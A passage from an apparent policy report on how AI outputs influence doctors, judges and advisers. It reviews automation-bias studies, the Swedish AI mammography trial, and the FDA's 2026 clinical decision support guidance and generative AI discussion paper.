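Agreement rates can be similar even when the AI's influence differs, as the last two rows show. Doctors agreed with the AI about equally often on X-rays and MRI scans. But the X-ray readers changed nearly a quarter of their answers and doubled their odds of being right, while the MRI readers hardly changed their answers. High agreement can also hide shared mistakes. In the ECG study, the doctor and the AI were both wrong in 27% of the cases where they agreed.

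The MRI radiologists' odds of keeping a wrong answer were nearly seven times their odds of accepting a correction. But they had no general reason to defer to the AI, since they were right 79% of the time unaided and it was right 80% of the time. The X-ray result, the most striking in the table, comes from seven people reading twelve images each.

"Appropriate influence" compares how often people relied on the AI sensibly with how often they would seem to do so by chance. It was slightly negative across the four studies combined. The measure puts experts at a disadvantage. When the doctor and the AI are both right from the start, the doctor gets credit only if their confidence rises, so a specialist who was already certain of the right answer gets none.

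The automation-bias scores ran from 0.02 to 0.30, so in all four studies people resisted wrong advice more often than it misled them. This is only partly reassuring, because participants in every study had to give their own answer before seeing any advice. The method needs that first answer as a baseline for measuring change. Professionals see chart summaries, search results and risk scores at the top of a file before they have formed a first answer, and the influence index cannot measure how these affect that first view.

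A 2023 experiment with mammograms had much more worrying results. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion and showed them a suggested category for each, supposedly from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

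Two plausible reasons for the contrast with the four studies in the table are that the radiologists rating mammograms had not committed to an answer first and that they saw a run of ten correct suggestions. The researchers also chose the error rate, and a screening clinic would soon stop using a product that was wrong in 30% of cases. Still, the drop among very experienced readers is hard to attribute to lack of skill.

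### Doctors working with language models

Language models can explain their advice fluently, and a doctor can question them, so their influence may differ from that of a flag or a suggested category. Trial results have been mixed. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors. Those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access evidently ignored much good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias.

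*From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial in which 92 physicians planned treatment for complex cases. Physicians with GPT-4 did better than those without it, and GPT-4 on its own did about as well as the physicians who used it. Other studies have found over-reliance on AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect support made their decisions less accurate than they had been without AI.

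Rahdari and colleagues watched 12 clinicians work through complicated cases with AI. The clinicians typed in detailed patient information but used the model like a reference book, scanning the answer for a single cue that confirmed what they thought and then moving on. They examined the AI's reasoning more critically when a visual layout presented it. The sample is too small to estimate how common this behaviour is, but it suggests why the 2024 trial found so little benefit. It also suggests that what stands out in an answer matters more than the answer's length or thoroughness.

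*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a 2026 experiment in which an AI listened to simulated consultations and made suggestions while the doctor was still gathering information. The researchers reported a sign of over-reliance and concluded that the value of such a tool may depend on how its suggestions fit into the doctor's reasoning as well as on how good the model is.

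The best field evidence on early influence shows no effect. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, in which some patients used a chatbot before their consultation. A classifier did little better than guessing when it tried to tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The two sets of notes also showed no significant differences in history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, tests ordered or treatment plans.

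The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote. That seems fair, but the test was designed to detect systematic differences. If the chatbot had steered one doctor towards heart failure and another away from it, the two errors could have cancelled out in the comparison.

### When the model's own advice depends on wording

The wording of a case can also affect the model's answer. Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 ten short clinical cases, each in two versions with the same facts, and had it answer as 500 imaginary clinicians of different specialties and experience. GPT-4 recommended lung cancer surgery in 75% of answers when the case gave the survival rate, but in only 12% when it gave the matching mortality rate. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like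 cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports that this 63-point gap is nearly twice the 34 points earlier studies had found among human doctors.

The order of the facts also affected which diagnoses GPT-4 listed. It always included a blood clot in the lung when a case began with the patient coughing up blood, but did so only 26% of the time when the same case began with the patient's history of chronic lung disease. In the invented emergency case, the summary opened with the woman's heart failure and ended with her knee operation. If a doctor had pasted that summary into GPT-4 for a second opinion, the recommendation might have had the same slant.

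These figures are out of date, as are both models in the study, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini-1.0-Pro. Gemini showed no framing effect on the surgery question, and on some other questions it erred in the opposite direction from people. GPT-4 simulated all 500 clinicians, so the percentages describe the tendencies of one model rather than a range of independent opinions. *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, from the same period, tested six models on 1,273 medical exam questions rewritten to invite common biases, and GPT-4 stood out for its resilience. It may have done better there because exam questions have correct answers, while deciding whether to operate is partly a matter of judgment. Newer models may do better on both tests, but a hospital would have to test the one it uses to find out.

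### Judges and risk scores

In law, researchers have mostly studied risk scores for criminal defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review this work and distinguish how well a score predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and what happens when a judge sees it. A good score may not improve decisions if judges ignore it or follow it only when they would have made the same decision anyway.

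The strongest study of how seeing a score affects judges is the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases. Some judges' files included the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on nine factors that US courts use in deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Judges who saw it followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Yet they did not differ significantly from judges without it in how often they released people who went on to reoffend, or in how often they were too strict with people who would not have. The 70% is another agreement rate, and many of those judges had probably reached the same view without the score.

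Following the score more often might not have helped. One analysis found that the Public Safety Assessment alone made more errors than the judges did and recommended cash bail unnecessarily. A different algorithm did far better in a simulation with past bail cases, where following its advice could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. But that figure assumes that every judge follows the algorithm's advice, which does not happen in practice.

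Lay people in laboratory studies also changed their predictions only a little after seeing algorithmic advice. In one 2019 experiment, participants changed them in 7% of cases. In another that year, participants who saw the advice predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the algorithm alone, and the advice had unequal effects on high-risk Black and white defendants. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found that courts using risk scores sent somewhat fewer people to jail, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

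Judges sometimes override risk scores for poor reasons. In Virginia, where courts have used a risk score in sentencing since 2003, judges departed from its advice by giving Black defendants longer sentences. In a study of 62 other judges, some outperformed the algorithm by noticing aggravating circumstances that it did not consider. Others did worse, partly because they jailed people with out-of-state addresses, which predicted little.

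Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most, and that the evidence should calm fears of automation bias in the courts. In Virginia, the score's influence declined over time. Their conclusion seems right for scores like these. But most of the instruments are simple statistical formulas with a few inputs, such as age and criminal record, and a judge can recognize them as such. A summary of a 300-page filing contains no single number for a judge to distrust. The review also cites a 1975 study in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Judges are open to influence before they decide, and risk scores may be a weak form of it.

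There is much less evidence on judges or lawyers who read AI summaries or drafts. Two recent experiments instead tested language models as judges. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a car accident case that researchers had earlier given to 61 US federal judges. The versions differed in which state's law applied, whether the legal test was a firm rule or a looser standard, and which party seemed more sympathetic. Unlike the judges, GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time. *Judge AI* (2026) likewise found that a language model followed precedent more faithfully than human judges did.

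These results show that a model could write an accurate draft ruling, but not how a judge who began from that draft would treat the arguments it left out. Researchers could easily run an experiment on the invented contract dispute by giving lawyers the same ten cases in two different orders and asking what settlement they would accept.

### Loan officers and advisers

These studies apply to finance only by analogy. A loan officer who sees a predicted chance of default is in a similar position to a judge who sees a risk score, and may use it just as selectively. But a bank can penalise a loan officer for departing from the score, which nobody can easily do to a judge. Scores may therefore influence loan officers more than the modest effects in court suggest.

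Research on lending also faces a difficulty that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe for bail. Researchers can see whether a released defendant reoffends, but not what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A bank likewise learns whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it refused would have. If a score's display made loan officers too cautious, the bank's records would show fewer defaults but would not show how many of the refused applicants would have repaid.

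The closest evidence on how a ranked list of funds influences an adviser is probably the experiment in which a summary shifted shoppers' ratings about twice as much when it came before the reviews as when it came after. Advisers may respond differently from shoppers, and an adviser who knows the funds well may barely look at the order. Any estimate of the effect's size in either financial setting is still a guess.

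### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest trial in this field gives a more favourable picture of AI than the laboratory studies, in which AI advice looks risky or, at best, modestly useful. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of this randomised trial in Sweden's breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 105,915 women either to screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

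According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. Screening with AI support caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual method, the medical reference service epocrates reports. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. With AI support, radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

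Two findings count against the possibility that the higher detection rate with AI came from finding growths that would never have caused harm. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. Cancers found between screenings were also slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). That difference was not statistically significant, but it does not suggest that AI led radiologists to miss more cancers.

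This is strong evidence that AI can improve experts' judgment in ordinary clinics and on a large scale. It is weaker evidence about presentation, because the trial compared one complete way of working with another and cannot separate the effect of the marks on the image from the effect of sending the riskiest scans to two readers. A Korean study helps a little, because a single radiologist reads each scan there, with no sorting. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI support in that study raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women without a significant rise in recalls for further tests. The researchers did not randomise the women, but the result suggests that the AI's findings themselves help the reader.

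Radiologists in the Swedish trial did better with AI, although wrong suggestions had badly misled the 27 radiologists in the laboratory study. Both results can be true because the laboratory study measured the damage from each wrong suggestion, while the Swedish trial measured the net result over a whole screening programme. A reader who relies heavily on a tool can benefit overall if it is usually right, even though each wrong suggestion does harm. The net effect depends on how often the tool errs and whether the reader would have avoided those errors without it.

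### From vignettes to practice

Most of these experiments used vignettes, which are short written or recorded cases with a known right answer. Researchers can keep the facts of a vignette fixed and change only the display, which they can't do with two real patients. They can also include rare events, such as wrong advice stated confidently, as often as they need. Vignettes are the right method for testing whether wording or order can change a professional's choice at all, and the experiments show fairly clearly that prescriptive wording can.

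Vignette studies are a poor guide to how large the effect is in practice. Researchers usually set the AI to be wrong more often than a marketable product would be. Participants cannot open the full chart, phone a colleague or wait an hour to see whether the patient improves, all of which would tend to weaken a misleading first impression. In studies of risk scores, participants typically see a tidy list of relevant facts, while a judge also has to consider police reports and victims' statements.

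Other features of the laboratory may make the effect look too small. People who know researchers are watching them probably take more care than they would at the end of a night shift. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment in which non-experts moved further away from an AI's wrong prediction when they had more time, so the effect may be larger on a busy ward than in a quiet online survey. An hour-long experiment also cannot show whether, after a year of daily use, doctors would learn where a tool fails or stop checking it.

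Field trials avoid most of these problems, but they compare a tool with no tool, or one workflow with another, and seldom vary the wording or layout. A hospital could combine the two methods by randomly varying the order of facts in the summaries from its existing tool. To test the invented emergency case, it could put recent operations first in half of the summaries, then count how many patients with shortness of breath were scanned for a blood clot and how many scans found one. It would also have to follow the patients for some weeks, because a clot that the first doctor missed may be found only when the patient returns.

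## Supporting or directing a clinician: the US test for medical software

In the United States, whether a regulator examines a chart-summary tool before doctors use it depends mainly on whether the software counts as a medical device. A maker may need FDA clearance or approval to sell a device, but not to sell software that falls outside the definition.

Congress set the current boundary in December 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act removed five kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, by FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026), lists four of them as software for running a health facility, for encouraging a healthy lifestyle, for keeping patient records, and for storing, transferring or displaying data. The fifth is clinical decision support, which section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes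 only if it meets four criteria.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The agency issued this guidance on 6 January and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. The guidance is not binding on the agency or on software makers, and "should" in it means that something is recommended. The FDA applies the criteria to each function separately, so one product can have both regulated and unregulated parts.

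### The four criteria

Under the criterion on images and signals, the maker must not intend the software to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a monitor or sensor. Software that works from a radiologist's written report meets this criterion, but software that looks for a bleed on a CT scan does not. The FDA also considers the number of measurements. It accepts a single glucose result from a laboratory, but it treats a continuous glucose monitor's readings as a pattern. It also treats five consecutive heartbeat intervals as a pattern, even when a portable monitor has saved them to the patient's record.

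The medical information criterion requires the software to display, analyse or print medical information about either the patient or medicine in general. This covers information clinicians might discuss with each other or with a patient, such as symptoms and test results, as well as guidelines and published studies. A tool meets the criterion if it drafts the summary of a radiology report from the radiologist's own findings and suggests a diagnosis based on clinical guidelines. According to Faruq and Deoras, the same tool fails if it bases the diagnosis on information that cannot be traced to well-understood and accepted sources.

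To meet the support criterion, software must support health professionals, or give them recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. A tool that finds a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) in a patient's record and lists treatments in order of priority passes. A tool that analyses the record and sounds an alarm for sepsis fails because it gives a specific diagnosis. An insulin calculator for diabetic patients also fails because its user is not a health professional.

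The independent review criterion requires the software to let professionals check the basis for its recommendations, so that they rely mainly on their own judgment. In two of the FDA's examples, a tool ranks approved treatments by analysing patients' outcomes in a database of clinical studies. The cancer drug tool meets the criterion because it gives the doctor the full study reports, the basis of the ranking, the studies that best match the patient, and the warnings on each drug's label. The depression tool does not meet it because it leaves out the full reports and does not show which studies best match the patient.

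A large training set does not make up for missing explanations. Another of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. It fails the test because the doctor cannot tell which parts of the record it considered, whether its results would hold for other groups of patients, or which variables mattered most.

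Software that fails any one of the four criteria remains a device. Software that passes all four is still a device if it meets the legal criteria for the highest-risk class. Congress also let the health secretary bring a function back under device law after finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### What changed in 2026

The FDA published draft guidance on these criteria in 2017 and 2019 and a final version in September 2022. Under a draft policy, it would not have enforced device rules against certain low-risk tools for professionals, even if the professional could not check the basis of the advice. The final version dropped that policy (Arnold & Porter, 2022). Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including a senator who later chaired the Senate's health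 committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions with little basis in the statute and was holding back useful software.

The main change in January 2026 concerns software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA still considers such software to fail the support criterion because it gives a specific output instead of options. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements, a policy known as enforcement discretion. The guidance pairs examples that qualify with similar ones that do not.

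| Software the FDA intends to leave alone | A version it still regulates | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours | Urgency |
| Recommends a specific antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Use of a signal |
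| Assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to one course of care | Does the same for acute back pain after an injury | Urgency |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during the operation or hospital stay from near real-time measurements | Urgency |

Software in the left-hand column is still legally a device. The FDA has only said that it will not act, and it could reverse that policy without Congress. The policy's condition is also harder to apply than it looks, because the maker has to be the first to judge whether only one option is medically appropriate, for patients it has never seen. In one example, a tool may show a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". Other examples fit the policy awkwardly, since a predicted risk of heart disease is not an option that a doctor could choose. In practice, it seems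 the FDA will tolerate many risk scores and single recommendations as long as the doctor has time to think.

In 2022 the FDA read the support criterion as ruling out software for time-critical decisions. Faruq and Deoras explain that the agency has dropped that reading but still considers time pressure under the independent-review criterion, which asks whether a professional can review the basis of a recommendation. A tool for time-critical decisions therefore fails that criterion, so the new enforcement discretion does not cover it. The reissue on 29 January deleted two leftover references to the 2022 reading.

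The FDA made these revisions without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size. They also point out that the FDA's commissioner presented the revisions as a way to promote innovation in AI, although the guidance does not specifically discuss AI. The reissued text mentions "AI/ML techniques" only in passing, as one method a maker might describe. The law firm Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), describes the updates as incremental. That is a fair description of the legal interpretation, which changed only slightly, but the change could decide whether a company whose product names one drug applies to the FDA at all.

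### Where influence ends and direction begins

The FDA says software can meet the support criterion if it serves to "enhance, inform and/or influence" a professional's decision, but not if its maker intends it to "replace or direct" the professional's judgment. The 2022 guidance used the same phrases, as quoted in the National Law Review. Congress and the FDA therefore expected exempt software to influence doctors, and left the doctor to judge the result.

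The FDA decides whether software directs or supports a clinician mainly by the form of its output. One specific diagnosis or treatment counts as direction, and a list of options counts as support. The test does not depend on whether the wording is prescriptive or descriptive. The FDA regulates a tool that raises "signs of sepsis" as an alarm, even though the phrase only describes the patient. A list of treatments can pass as support, and the guidance has no rule on whether each item should read as an instruction or a possibility. In the crisis-hotline experiment, a biased recommendation changed what clinicians did and a biased flag had no detectable effect, so the FDA's test ignores a difference in wording that can matter a great deal.

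Ranked lists show the difficulty most clearly. A tool that names one drug where several would be suitable is a device, but it can stay unregulated if it puts the same drug at the top of a list of five. A doctor who reads only the first line gets the same advice, though the list does remind the doctor that there are alternatives. The FDA also addresses the order of the list to some extent under independent review. In the cancer example, the doctor can see that the ranking is based on survival in three small studies and can discount it.

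None of the four criteria covers who paid for a ranking, and Practice Fusion's opioid alert shows why that matters. If a vendor ranked an expensive drug first because its manufacturer paid, an honest account of the basis for the ranking would include the payment. But the FDA's guidance calls for information about data, methods and validation, and does not mention payments. The FDA also states that the guidance does not cover labelling requirements for decision support that a drug company distributes. This leaves the problem largely to the kickback laws.

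The FDA holds that automation bias grows in urgent situations, when the user has too little time to consider other information. It therefore concludes that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the independent-review criterion. This is one of the few places in US device law where software's legal status depends on a finding about how people use it.

The FDA applies this reasoning to the task for which the maker intends the software, but a doctor can be short of time on any task. The guidance treats a tool that lists heart-failure treatments the same way whether the cardiologist using it has a free afternoon or twelve patients in the waiting room, although the busier cardiologist is much less likely to open the studies behind the list.

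Two FDA passages come closest to a rule on presentation, but both concern the software's input. In the first, the FDA says that recommendations should rest on inputs that "do not omit material information". In the second, it recommends that the output flag missing or corrupted input data to the doctor. Neither covers a summariser that reads a patient's whole chart and then leaves a fainting episode out of its summary, because the input was complete and uncorrupted.

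In the second passage, the FDA says that the information a professional needs for independent review should avoid overload, put the most decision-relevant information first and make further detail available. This sensible advice does address order, and it would count against a tool that buried the reason for its recommendation. But relevance depends on the diagnosis the doctor is considering. A recent knee operation is highly relevant to a doctor who suspects a blood clot and close to irrelevant to one who suspects heart failure, so a maker could defend listing it early or late. The FDA adds that developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the criterion, but it does not say when they need it or what the test should measure.

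Both passages mainly concern the basis for a recommendation. The FDA relies on the professional for the facts about the patient, and its examples repeatedly describe output that a professional should review, revise and finalise. Doctors' professional duties also require them to exercise judgment. Professional review works well for a wrong dose, which a doctor can see and correct, but less well when the text omits something or presents information in a misleading order, because the text then contains nothing to revise.

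### The chart summary under the four criteria

In the hypothetical emergency case, the patient was a woman who was short of breath. The AI summary began with her heart failure and didn't mention her recent knee operation, the clue to a clot in the lung, until the last line. The doctor relied on the summary without opening her chart.

It is safer to assume that the four criteria apply to a summariser that picks facts and writes new sentences, though this is not certain. The FDA notes that software which only displays or prints medical information under the exclusions for records and data is not decision support, and those exclusions can keep it outside device law. But such a summariser does more than display the record, and the FDA's background description of decision support includes focused summaries of patient data.

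The summary meets the criterion on images and signals as long as the software reads only notes, letters and laboratory results. It could fail this criterion if the software also interpreted the woman's hourly oxygen readings, because the FDA regards such readings as a pattern. It easily meets the criterion on medical information, since a list of her conditions and operations is the kind of information two doctors would discuss.

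The summary probably also meets the support criterion. The FDA lists patient summaries among the outputs that qualify, although its examples are modest. One tool suggests assessments before a patient goes home, and another gathers instructions for discharge papers. Doctors do not use either to form a first view of what is wrong. Still, the summary names no diagnosis or treatment. The order of its contents favours heart failure, but the FDA allows software to influence a doctor's judgement.

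The criterion in doubt is independent review. The statute requires that a professional be able to review the basis for the software's recommendations, and this software makes none. If the order of the facts amounts to a hint of heart failure, the basis for that hint is the chart, which the doctor could have opened. The criterion concerns what the maker intends the software to let the doctor do, so the doctor's failure to look does not count against the software.

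Urgency could still change whether the tool is a device. If the maker sells it to help emergency doctors decide what to do about breathless patients, the FDA would have good grounds to call that a critical, time-sensitive task, which would make the tool a device. But if the maker sells it to the whole hospital for reviewing records, it is probably outside device law, even when an emergency doctor uses it. Goodman, Yi and Morgan asked the FDA in 2024 to clarify when a request turns a summariser into a device. None of the FDA's 2026 examples settles a case like this one.

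If the summary had ended with "likely worsening heart failure", it would have given a specific diagnosis, and the tool would have failed the support criterion. Enforcement discretion would not have applied, because a clot was far from highly improbable. The tool would have become a regulated device because it stated its conclusion openly, where the doctor could question it, while a tool that only implied the same conclusion through the order of its summary would not have.

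The FDA's line is partly defensible. A stated diagnosis probably sways more doctors than an awkward order of facts does, and the best evidence so far on the effect of order comes from studies of shoppers. But Mastrianni and colleagues suspect that doctors read a summary less critically than a recommendation, and nobody has measured which effect is larger on a real ward. For now, a maker who wants to avoid regulation has a reason to remove conclusions from a summary, but no legal reason to check what the order of its facts suggests.

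### The discussion paper on generative AI

The Cures Act predates the language models that now write chart summaries. On 18 August 2026 the FDA's device centre published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on generative AI (models that produce new text, images or other content). The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. It leaves open whether the FDA has the legal powers to do what the paper discusses. The centre asked for comments by 19 October.

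Generative tools are difficult to regulate because they accept open-ended requests, give varying answers, carry out several tasks and change when a supplier updates the underlying model, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA's device centre suggests assessing each function by both what it does and how serious the consequences would be if somebody relied on an incorrect output.

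*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels on the axis of activity. A function can give non-directive information, direct somebody to act, take action under a professional's supervision, or act fully autonomously. A score for the risk of heart disease is non-directive, whereas telling a patient to seek emergency care directs action. The axis of consequences runs from limited to severe. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, gives some of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy and advising whether chest pain needs a trip to the emergency department both only provide information, but the first carries little risk and the second a great deal. When no human is involved, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting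 clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for device risk, which considers the probability and severity of harm. As a function becomes more autonomous, fewer people can catch a wrong output before it affects the patient, so harm becomes more likely. This reasoning is plausible for a robot that prescribes. For software that only gives a doctor information, it assumes that the doctor will catch the error. The mammogram experiment, in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced readers, suggests that doctors sometimes do not.

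The device centre examines direction more closely here than in the January guidance. Innolitics reports that the centre treats directiveness as a continuum and judges it by substance, so a maker cannot make an instruction less directive by adding "talk to your doctor". The centre would also judge a chatbot over a realistic conversation, because an exchange that begins with general information can drift towards telling the user what to do. It also asks whether risk depends on the user, since a patient may be unable to assess an answer that a doctor could, and a general practitioner may be less able to do so than a specialist. Arnold & Porter note that the centre links this point to the independent-review criterion.

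If the FDA applied that approach to exempt software, it could ask whether the top item on a ranked list works as an instruction in practice. The approach might make little difference for the chart summary, which would still count as non-directive, or nearly so. More importantly, the axis of consequences concerns an incorrect output, and every line of the summary was correct. A missed clot in the lung can be fatal, but the framework has no obvious way to account for a death that results from where a correct statement was placed.

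The proposals for testing are more promising. The device centre wants to assess generative tools somewhat as doctors are assessed, by testing their competence and then monitoring them in use. According to Innolitics, it would test "the final user-facing device". The tests would include the instructions and settings that shape a summary, and a maker could not rely on the underlying model's exam scores.

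The testing would begin with benchmarks, meaning standard tests that do not involve patient care. Innolitics lists ten elements, from which the FDA would choose according to a tool's purpose and risk. Several bear on presentation:

- whether the tool settles on one diagnosis too early
- whether it expresses false confidence about disputed or outdated information
- whether its way of communicating is coercive or encourages automation bias
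- whether its answers change when somebody rephrases the request or reorders the input

A test that reorders the facts of a case would have shown that GPT-4 listed a blood clot as a possible diagnosis less often when the case opened with the patient's chronic lung disease. A test for settling on a diagnosis too early might catch a summary that mentions a recent operation last, if the testers included such a case.

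Clinical confirmation would follow the benchmarks, and the device centre describes five methods for it. A maker could run the tool on past patients' records, run it in a live clinic while hiding its output from staff, test it with actors playing patients, have clinicians judge its output on real cases, or carry out a prospective study. The FDA would not always require a prospective study. This matters for assessing how the tool's presentation influences clinicians, because hidden output cannot influence anyone and a run on old records involves no new decision. Clinicians who find a summary fair when they review it at leisure may still be misled by it on a night shift. Only a study in which doctors make decisions with the tool, on actors or real patients, would measure its influence on them.

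For outputs with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the tool with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or with a typical clinician. The panel could say which facts belong at the top of the emergency summary. The FDA would also let a language model grade the answers if it met the same standards of independence as a human expert. A model could check thousands of summaries for missing operations, but it would be a poor substitute for a tired doctor reading them, because models and people do not always respond to wording in the same way.

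The device centre also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers might repeat the benchmarks, watch for declining performance and have independent clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs. Innolitics strongly favours this approach, arguing that a study before launch tests one frozen version of a product that will soon change. Innolitics has a commercial interest, as its clients would spend less before earning anything, but its argument is a good one for summaries. A reviewer who compared real charts with real summaries would see omissions that no one had thought to test for in a benchmark. Lenz is sceptical because the centre has proposed the same exchange for other devices but been reluctant to make it in practice. Lenz also finds that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are largely new names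 for verification and validation, which device makers already do.

The paper's main limit is that it covers only devices. A hospital-wide chart summariser that passes the four criteria would face none of the paper's tests. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the paper does not explain which generative functions are devices. The paper also does not match regions of the grid to the three existing device classes or to particular amounts of evidence.

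### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 conflicting comments, according to *GenAI*, a report by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. That argument is in tension with the exemption for decision support, since Congress freed that software from device law because a professional could check it. The groups are discussing devices, but their argument applies at least as well to an unregulated summary, whose maker chose the order of the information and can test it on thousands of charts.

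Business groups worry more about the reach of the rules. In its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants the FDA to refine them. It insists that "device" should not include software functions outside the statutory definition. It agrees that patient safety and oversight by clinicians should be central, but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. Under the Chamber's approach, most chart summaries would still fall outside the definition of a device.

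The AMA has separately called for oversight that is proportionate to risk, protects patients and supports innovation. Few would object to that, but there is disagreement about how much the regulatory system must change to achieve it. After an FDA advisory meeting on generative AI in November 2024, the device makers' lobby AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its routes to market, according to *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025).

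*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that in early November 2026 the FDA still planned to develop a policy. A spokesperson for the health department told MedTech Dive that the exercise would inform future guidance. That guidance could take a while. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in general in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the key guidance followed years later. In the meantime, the January guidance still determines which summaries and ranked lists the FDA examines.

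## Independent professional judgment in medicine, law and the courts

US medical device law leaves many chart summaries and ranked lists unregulated because a professional can review them before deciding. Medical boards, bar authorities and courts determine what that professional must do. Most of their codes predate AI, and they rely on the even older idea of independent professional judgment.

Independent professional judgment is a practitioner's own reasoned view of what a particular patient, client or case requires. In lawyers' codes, "independent" traditionally meant free from other people's interests, so that whoever pays the bill may not direct the advice. In guidance on AI, it mostly means that the practitioner must do the reasoning instead of adopting a machine's. For example, a sponsored opioid alert threatens a doctor's freedom from outside interests, while a badly ordered chart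 summary from an honest vendor threatens only the doctor's reasoning.

### Checking, judging and answering

Professional codes often do not distinguish between three duties: checking that an output is true, forming one's own judgment of the case, and accepting responsibility for the result.

A practitioner can check an answer, reach their own judgment or be responsible for the result without the other two. A lawyer may confirm that every case cited in an AI memo is genuine, then adopt the memo's conclusion without thinking about it. A doctor may diagnose pneumonia without reading the AI's report. A partner who signs an associate's brief is responsible for it even without having checked it or thought about it.

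Breaches of these duties also leave different evidence. A citation to a case that does not exist proves that nobody checked it, and a signature identifies who is responsible for a document. But a lawyer's letter to a client can read the same whether or not the lawyer formed the view in it independently. Disciplinary bodies need evidence, which probably helps explain why so many rules on AI concern false citations.

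A realistic test of independent judgment is whether practitioners can give reasons for their conclusion and have considered the main facts against it. No professional code can require a view free of outside influence, since doctors have always learned from colleagues and textbooks. The test is still hard to meet when a tool has summarised the case, because the summary may have left out the facts against the conclusion.

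### Doctors who follow or reject AI advice

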